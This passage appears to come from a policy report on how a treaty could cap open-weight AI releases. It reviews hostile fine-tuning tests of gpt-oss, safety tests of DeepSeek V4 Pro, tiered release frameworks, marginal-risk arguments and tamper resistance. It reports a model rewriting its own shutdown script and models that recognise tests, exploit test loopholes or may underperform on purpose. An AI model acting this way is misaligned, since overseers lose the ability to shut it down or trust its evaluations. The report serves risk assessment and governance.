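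Casper and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the cost of fine-tuning makes tampering tests especially hard to run across the thousands of existing open models. A treaty body could probably run them only on a short list of candidates.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build a similar one from scratch. They simulated this attack by retraining a near-final version of the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

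The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without hurting its score on a general science test. For biology, they also gave it a web browser and trained it on public and internal biology datasets. They had found that it was furthest behind experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

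The researchers compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

| Biology test | Expert level | gpt-oss-120b after hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | About level with o3 |
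| Finding errors in protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below o3, ahead of the other open models tested |

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on the tacit-knowledge test, while Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model scored one point above it. The two figures may refer to different versions of gpt-oss. Either way, the models were practically level, since some of the study's margins of error were several points wide. If a treaty had set its limit at o3's score on this test, chance could have determined whether OpenAI was allowed to release the model. Zhang also reports that the best models came within five points of the estimated expert level.

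The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped run four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. So the paper's summary that gpt-oss underperforms o3 is accurate for OpenAI's internal tests but not really for the external ones.

Hostile training had much less effect in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and then tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model broke through any of them without hints.

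Most of the failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking: the model lost time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Newer models are much better at long tasks, and the cyber results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest that this improvement carries over to hacking. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what hostile fine-tuning would do to an open model today.

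OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI took outside advice on the method, but it had a product to launch, and it set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results itself. A treaty would presumably give at least some of those jobs to somebody else. However, few outsiders could have attacked the model as effectively, because the study relied on training methods that OpenAI does not share.

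### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Outside testers often have only the same access as customers. When DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not retrain its weights. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. It published the results in November 2026.

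The model scored below both the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas of dangerous capability tested. A capability cap that allowed the leading open models of 2026 would therefore have allowed this one too.

The model's safeguards did worse, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around them. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI concluded that a model with weaker dangerous abilities can still be riskier to deploy, especially with open weights.

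In one test of loss of control, the model could rewrite the script meant to shut it down, and it did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% figure applies to an open release, because the guardrails stay on the provider's servers. Someone with the weights could also raise that rate by training the model to resist shutdown. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

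Both shutdown figures are uncertain. Concordia AI found frequent signs that the model detected that this benchmark was a test, and urges caution in interpreting the result. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the shutdown script as a puzzle meant to be solved.

Whether a model rewrites a shutdown script depends more on its inclinations than on its abilities, and a user can change those inclinations with a little training. Tests of whether a model could copy itself to other machines or act covertly for long periods are therefore more useful for a release cap. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had limited ability to do either.

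### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, sets out how a developer should use such test results to make decisions about open weights. It uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings that call for stronger precautions, both taken from a general framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. When Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied an earlier version to leading models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biology and self-replication, no model crossed a red line.

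Tse and colleagues judge risk on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what supervision. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from criminals to careless operators. Enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. Societal resilience is how well a society can limit the damage, for example by patching software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

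A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Open release makes the first two worse even if the model stays the same, so Tse and colleagues want a lower limit for open models than for hosted ones. They don't say how much lower, but if the limit for hosted models were 20 steps on AISI's network, the limit for open models might be 15.

The right margin depends on whether the testers modify the model. If they test only the intact model, the margin has to cover everything that fine-tuning could unlock, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning unlocks more in larger models. If the testers have already removed the model's safeguards and retrained it, the margin only has to cover what they missed and the wider exposure that comes with open release.

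Resilience is hard to account for in a treaty because it varies between countries. A model that can write exploits may do little damage in a country that patches its systems within days and a great deal in one whose hospitals run old software. Published weights reach both at once, so negotiators would have to set the limit for the more vulnerable country, help it catch up, or accept that it bears more of the risk. Tse and colleagues also recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. This is sensible for a company, but rival governments could easily reach different judgements about the same model.

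The judgement puts each model in one of three zones. The developer may publish a green-zone model in full if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered versions. For a yellow-zone model, the developer can release in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends release, reduces the risk if it can, and tests again. Developers should also retest after any material change to a model's training, its tools or the way they release it.

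The framework's example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Z.AI cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then opened the API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gave the partners some time to prepare, but the published model could still write the cheap Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported in October. Z.AI may have judged the risk acceptable. A treaty with a fixed limit on exploit-writing ability might have blocked the release, depending on where the limit was set.

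### When the tests are wrong

Tests can understate what a model can do. Suppose a treaty permits release when the measured score M is below a limit L, and the model's true ability is higher than M by some gap g. The rule then clears models with true ability almost up to L + g. A safety margin m changes the rule to

publish only if M < L − m

which keeps truly dangerous models out as long as m is at least as large as g.

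Nobody can observe g directly, and the best clue to it is how much the score rises as testers try harder. Wallace and colleagues tried several further ways of drawing out gpt-oss's hacking ability, and none raised the score by more than four percentage points, so a small margin might have been enough for hacking. On the questions about biological threats, removing refusals took the score from zero to above the expert level, so a margin that suits one field can be useless in another.

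Larger training sets, better tools, and retraining on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data could have raised the scores. The scores also depend on the number of attempts. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine can make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't. A treaty should therefore set the number of attempts along with the score.

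Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that underperforms on purpose could be cleared for release. Fine-tuning that rewards success on dangerous tasks should make such underperformance less likely, which is another reason to require it. Exploiting loopholes can also inflate a score. Concordia AI saw some tendency in V4 Pro to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, and Wallace and colleagues had to block every website they could find with solutions to their hacking challenges.

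Even an accurate score may overstate the harm. The best evidence so far is the trial by Hong and colleagues. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

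The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The initial models included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues had picked these models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, and OpenAI had measured gpt-oss against o3. Despite the models' high scores, most novices who used them evidently did not become competent laboratory workers.

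One reason was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices could not tell they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

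They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Open models have since passed that general level of ability. The trial also took about eight months from first session to publication, which is longer than most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. A treaty body that waited for such a trial would therefore usually get results for outdated models. Studies on computers are quicker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* describes one in which 57 novices worked on written and programming tasks. That design can show whether novices get correct information from a model, but not whether they can use it to grow cells.

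So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a treaty permitted release whenever a trial like this found no significant difference, then almost two times in three it would clear a model that doubled novices' odds of success.

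The treaty could instead require the developer to show that even the top of the plausible range is below a limit. On the pooled estimate of 2.62, the mid-2025 models would pass with a limit of three times the normal success rate but fail with a limit of two times. Larger trials would narrow the range but cost more and take longer to organise.

A requirement that developers prove their models safe becomes harder to meet as models improve. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A treaty that required such assurance would probably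 forbid open release of any model as capable as Opus 4.6, whether or not the model was dangerous.

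## Marginal risk and the choice of what to compare a release with

Opponents of release caps often argue that regulators should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who want to cause harm can already use published models, search engines and textbooks.
2. Blocking a release prevents only the harm that they couldn't, or wouldn't, have caused with those.
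3. Blocking a release also has a cost, because researchers, businesses and defenders lose the model too.
4. Regulators should therefore block a release only if the harm it adds outweighs the benefits it adds.

Marginal risk is a difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. This method is hard to object to, since one would assess any other decision the same way. Most of the disagreement is about the risk without the release, which depends on what attackers could do with existing tools and on what other developers would publish anyway. Nobody can measure all of that, so in practice testers compare the new model with a reference model that is already available.

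### Origins of the argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
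5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to show how much risk open models added. Some studies seemed to disagree because they covered different steps. In their own two worked examples, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in the production of fake sexual images of real people.

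The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also assessed marginal risk in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights, comparing open models with both closed models and other technologies. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. People often cite the report as an endorsement of open weights, but they usually leave out that it did not rule out future restrictions. The models it considered were also far weaker than today's.

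The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts the comparison but warns against applying it one release at a time. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable by itself. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

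Tse and colleagues propose a framework that sets precautions by comparing an open model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level would go through standardised tests, and one well below that level would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

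On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy based largely on comparisons with other models. One of the fullest accounts is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. DeepSeek puts each candidate in one of three tiers, which determines the requirements for publishing its weights.

| Tier | Position of the model | Requirements for publishing the weights |
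|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier reference | Red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably outlast release, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

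The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a tier separately in each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model that is mediocre overall could be L3 in cyberattack. The frontier reference is the set of leading closed models available to customers through an API, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so presumably a stronger model that a laboratory keeps private doesn't count.

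程 describes DeepSeek's L1 as lower risk than the best open model, while Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes it as lower capability. A model could be slightly less capable than the reference and still riskier, for instance because it runs on much cheaper hardware. A treaty would need to specify whether to compare models by risk or by capability.

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been L1 throughout, since Concordia AI found it weaker than the best open models in every dangerous capability Concordia tested. DeepSeek could then have published it under the standard procedure despite its poor resistance to misuse. This fits the marginal-risk argument, because an attacker who wants an unguarded model can already download a more capable one.

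DeepSeek's policy adds an absolute test for L3 models. The company may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is below its red lines by a margin. It takes these red lines from the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

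All of this depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. The company records the safety margin internally, and ChinaTechNews reports that it sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's departments, including management and product, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does keep the teams that test models separate from those that release them, which should help a little.

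It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. The document was missing from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) that shows the page before and after. The article relies on copies that users had saved and gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews described the policy on 5 December without mentioning that it was gone. DeepSeek may have removed it to make a correction or because it had second thoughts. Until the company explains, the document is better evidence of how a leading open developer might apply the marginal-risk argument than of DeepSeek's commitments.

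### An open or a closed reference model

The result can depend on which reference model is chosen. On the external biology tests, the version of gpt-oss-120b that Wallace and colleagues retrained for misuse added practically nothing compared with the closed o3, but a little compared with the open DeepSeek model.

Comparing a release with the best closed model is much more permissive than comparing it with the best open one. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, so a treaty that allowed any release below the closed frontier would have allowed nearly all open releases to date. It would also let closed laboratories loosen the cap by selling access to a better model, without publishing anything.

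Comparing an open-weight release with closed models on raw ability alone is also misleading. Wallace and colleagues used a non-refusing version of o3 that ordinary customers could not get, and those customers also face the host's monitoring, filters and bans. An attacker may therefore get much less help from a closed model than the model is capable of giving.

Attackers still get some help from closed models, since some get past the safeguards and others buy access from illegal resellers. The fairest closed baseline would therefore be the help a determined attacker gets from hosted models. Testers could estimate this by trying to misuse the models as a customer would, but the estimate would change whenever a company updated its filters.

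Two open models with the same score can differ in risk. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. If a developer publishes a model that is no better but runs on a laptop, a comparison of scores would show no added risk, although many more people could use it. A good comparison would therefore record the computing power and expertise needed to run and modify each model, as well as its abilities.

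### How the baseline rises

Suppose a treaty permits any release that exceeds the best published model by no more than 5%. Each release then becomes the reference for the next. If the initial level is B, the level after n such releases is

B × 1.05^n

which is 2.08 × B after fifteen releases. No single release added more than 5%, but together they have doubled the level. With a new leader every two months, this would take two and a half years.

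Small increases in capability can also add up to a different kind of danger. Suppose the best open model completes an average of 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated corporate network, about where GLM-5.2 stalled. If each release may get 5% further than the last, the 13th can pass 20 steps and the 22nd can complete the whole attack, even though it is only 5% better than a model that was already public.

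The rule also gives the least careful developer the most influence. If one firm publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every other firm is allowed to publish something similar. The withdrawn US export rule had the same weakness, because it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. DeepSeek's policy has a milder version of this weakness. If a careless release crossed a red line, weaker models would move into L1, where DeepSeek doesn't require a red-line analysis, even if some of them crossed the same line. A thorough standard assessment might still catch them.

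A developer can also lower a model's tier by waiting. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that matches the closed frontier in January is L3. It may be L2 by summer because closed laboratories have sold access to a better model, and L1 as soon as another firm publishes stronger weights. The model is still as dangerous as it was in January. Defenders have had some months to prepare, which helps somewhat, but the tier would change even if no one had used that time.

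The comparison also goes wrong when several developers publish at once. If three firms release equally dangerous models on the same day and attackers use all of them, each firm can correctly say that its own release made no difference, because attackers would have used the other two models. Yet the three releases together made a great deal of difference. Comparing each release with a world that contains the other two therefore leaves no firm responsible for the harm.

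Models at the same level are not perfect substitutes, because one may be better in a particular language, cheaper to run or easier to retrain. Later models can therefore still add users, even though the first may have added most of the danger.

A comparison made at release also leaves out what people later do with the model. Tse and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example, writing that its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around the safeguards, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further.

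### Red lines, risk budgets and better defences

The simplest way to stop the ratchet is an absolute red line, a level of danger at which developers may not publish a model, regardless of what other models are available. In the AISI example, a limit of 20 steps would block the 13th release even though it was only 5% better than the 12th. Negotiators would have to agree on the number, which is much harder than agreeing to compare two models.

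An absolute line can also deprive people of a model while preventing little harm, for example if it blocks a model that completes 21 steps when the best public model already completes 25. To avoid this, a treaty could let developers publish any model that is either below the red line or no more capable than the best model public on the day the treaty takes effect. Later releases would not raise that reference.

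Another option is to track the cumulative increase in risk. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates cover a model's marginal and cumulative contributions, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined trend calls for a different threshold. A treaty could go further and set a budget for the total increase. If all releases together may raise the level of risk by at most 20% over five years, the budget allows three successive increases of 5%, which bring risk to 116% of its starting level. A fourth would bring it to 122%. A budget stops small increases from adding up without limit, but it gives developers a reason to release models quickly before their rivals use it up. The parties would also need a way to divide the budget, and it isn't obvious what division would be fair.

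Supporters of open release reply that defences improve too, so a level of ability that is dangerous today may be tolerable later. Cybersecurity provides good evidence for this. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

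But faster repairs don't protect people who haven't installed them, and attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw, as in Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox.

The defensive benefit of publishing a model's weights is only what defenders gain from having them. A company that finds flaws with a hosted model would still find them under a release cap. The gains from having the weights are real, but supporters of open release should measure them against existing tools too. If existing open models already meet defenders' needs, a new release adds little to defence, just as it supposedly adds little to attack.

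### Evidence that open models add to real harm

Tests show only what a model could do. The most relevant recent evidence of actual misuse is a report the NCSC published on 24 November 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had observed a marked rise in such attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported them. The attackers used automated hacking software originally meant for authorised security testing. The agency said AI had made attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper. It attributed this largely to the spread of such software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

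Both sides can cite the report. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that the tools their AI agents used gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could get. Attackers who can work faster and more cheaply can still attack more victims, and those extra attacks are added harm, though someone who measures marginal risk only by new abilities might conclude that the models added nothing.

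The evidence is weaker on how much of that harm comes from open weights. The NCSC named open models and resold access together, and Martin doesn't say how many attackers used each. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have turned to resellers. The hacking software could also explain part of the rise. Even if open models explain most of it, attackers may be using models released long ago, in which case blocking newer releases would not have prevented these attacks.

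An earlier NCSC forecast for the period to 2027 fits what the agency later saw. The NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. It judged it almost certain that most groups other than highly capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The forecast's accuracy makes the November report more credible as a description of the trend, but doesn't establish what caused the trend.

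The evidence varies in other fields. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues already saw considerable added risk from open image models. In biology, Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 closed models, but they compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. A treaty body would also want to know how much a new model adds to existing open ones. Measuring that would take a trial with a third group and considerably more participants.

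The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that open models add no harm, but not yet good enough to estimate numerically how much harm the next one will add. A treaty that required such an estimate before blocking a release would probably block very few releases.

### What a treaty changes

A developer acting alone can often argue that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. A treaty weakens that argument because it also binds many of the other developers.

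Suppose five developers can each build a model at some dangerous level, and each has a 50% chance of publishing it. From the point of view of any one of them, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes is

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94%

so its own release is decisive only about 6% of the time. If a treaty reliably stops three of the other four, its release is decisive 50% of the time. If it stops all four, the release is always decisive. The model hasn't changed, but its marginal risk is now sixteen times as high as before the treaty. (The example ignores timing. If the others would publish some months later, the first release also adds whatever harm people do in the meantime.)

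Unlike a developer, negotiators choose a rule for all members at once, so they should compare what attackers would have with all the releases the rule would allow to what they would have without them. In the ratchet example, the relevant increase is the doubling over fifteen releases, not the 5% from each. The baseline then consists mainly of models that are already public, whatever non-members publish, and the help attackers get from hosted services.

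If the United States and China both joined, members would control most of the rest. The treaty would cover Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are among the main publishers of open models, as well as American firms that publish weights. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have already announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of open weights. A treaty would give each firm some assurance that the others would do the same.

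The argument also applies when the stronger model comes from a developer outside the treaty. If a firm in a non-member country publishes a model above a fixed cap, the cap would still stop members from publishing models weaker than the one everybody can download. If the cap rises automatically to match the new model, a single outsider can loosen it for everyone, and a member's firm could arrange for a partner outside the treaty to publish first. The treaty body could instead test the outsider's model and vote on whether to change the reference. This would be slow, but members could still offer hosted access to their models in the meantime.

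### Compute caps and capability caps

A compute cap does not account for the baseline. A release cap of 10^25 FLOP would prevent a developer from publishing a new model equivalent to Llama 3.1 405B, which would add almost nothing now that people can download much better models. The same cap would have permitted DeepSeek-R1, which competed with the best closed models of its day and added a good deal to what was openly available.

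Negotiators could exempt models above the compute line that are shown to be no more dangerous than a named public model. That would remove the first problem but not the second, and it would require the capability evaluations that a compute cap is meant to avoid. But a careless release doesn't loosen a compute cap, because only the parties can move the line.

A capability cap can be fixed, or it can be relative to models already released. A fixed cap limits the total level of danger, but it may block a release that adds no harm because models past the cap are already available. A relative cap avoids this and is easier to apply, since testers can run the new model and an existing one through the same tests, and some of the errors in those tests will affect both scores alike. But each release it allows can raise the baseline for the next, so the total danger can keep rising.

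It seems best to use the comparison to decide how closely to examine a model, and a fixed line to decide whether the developer may publish it. DeepSeek's tiers come close to this for L2 and L3. A treaty could tighten them by also requiring a basic red-line check for L1, so that developers couldn't use a bad release elsewhere to justify their own.

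## Why release cannot be reversed and how a cap can allow for it

If a treaty body wrongly clears a model's weights for publication, nobody can recall the copies, whereas it can tell the developer of a hosted model to switch it off. Any release cap will sometimes let a dangerous model through, so negotiators need to decide beforehand how large a safety margin to include.

### What a developer can no longer do

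In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. The August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that open-weight model from the sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

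A developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the order.

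Flaws in an open model are also harder to repair. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and attackers will keep the old one. A Chinese standards body associated with the country's internet regulator warned in 2025 that open-sourcing foundation models would "complicate repairs", tech360.tv reported. It also worried that flaws could spread into products that other firms build on the models.

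The developer also can no longer monitor its users, so it can't ban the worst abusers or learn from what they try. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How long the danger lasts

The copies are permanent, but the danger may not be. Newer models overtake old ones, as happened to Llama 3.1 405B, and defences improve.

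Suppose a published model at first does h units of harm a month, and the rate halves every T months. The total harm is then

h × T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × h × T

If h is 10, the total is about 87 when the rate halves every six months and about 866 when it halves every five years. The same mistake does ten times as much harm in a field where defences take years to build, which is a reason to be stricter about biology than about hacking. The case for leniency on hacking is not overwhelming, though. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one working exploit while defenders must cover every weakness, and that early polling of experts suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term.

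People do less harm with an old model once newer ones are released, mainly because attackers switch to the newer ones. Total danger falls only if defences improve. An effective release cap makes dangerous releases rarer, but it also stops better models from appearing for download, so a dangerous model that slips through stays the best one available for longer.

An old model can also become more dangerous. Casper and colleagues point out that fairly simple changes can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised, and these untapped abilities are poorly understood in open models.

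### Can safeguards survive in the weights?

Permanence would matter less if a model's safeguards stayed in place whatever users did to it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which they survive deliberate retraining by someone who holds the weights. Safeguards that developers add after the main training run have very little of it. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

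O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, intervened earlier by removing texts related to biological threats from the training data, so that the model would never learn the material. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a warning list. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of all documents in the main training phase. A gentler filter, used only in the final phase, passed the flagged documents to a small language model that judged which ones were about biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

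They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no combination of safeguards withstood the strongest attack in the study. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the information by searching could read it themselves, so the first weakness may matter less than it seems. They also trained models on false information about the subject, which didn't clearly help. The models were small, each taking about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the usual formula, less than a hundredth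 of DeepSeek-V3's total.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the measured advantage of filtering could disappear. Developers therefore can't prove that a model is tamper-resistant by showing that they removed the dangerous information.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained specialised biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights, and the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data. Models trained on this filtered data did worse on tasks involving viral proteins and about as well on other tasks, and the effect grew with model size. Further training restored nearly all the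 lost performance, using at most about $80 of computing time for the largest model.

They also estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. Data and skill may be the real barrier, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data is. Compute is not a barrier. The most compute-intensive recovery that Maiwald and colleagues measured used at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 400 times less than the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, and no proposed training cap would cover it.

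*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the most promising recent result. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also trained the model against the unwanted subject at regular intervals throughout the main run, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 20 times as much retraining as one trained only on filtered data before it matched an ordinary model on medical text. At 113 million weights the advantage was only threefold, so the method seems to work better as models grow. But retraining the largest model still took only 2.1 million tokens, about 13 seconds of work for one H100 chip at full speed. Kimi K3 has more than two thousand times as many weights as that model, and the trend may or may not hold at that size.

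Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Hacking is an example, since defenders need to understand attacks.

A treaty should therefore give developers little credit for safeguards in the weights, and only after testers have tried hostile fine-tuning and recorded the resources this took. Few developers could claim much credit at present. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open models of 2025.

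### When waiting is worth the cost

Because nobody can undo a release, waiting to see whether a problem turns up can be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a model has a danger testers have missed, q the chance that a delay would reveal it, H the harm from releasing a model with that danger, and D the loss caused by the delay.

A developer that publishes now faces an expected harm of p × H. One that waits pays D and still faces p × (1 − q) × H, because the delay may reveal nothing. Waiting is better when

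p × q × H > D

The figures below are only illustrative, in arbitrary units.

| Case | p | q | H | D | p × q × H | Better choice |
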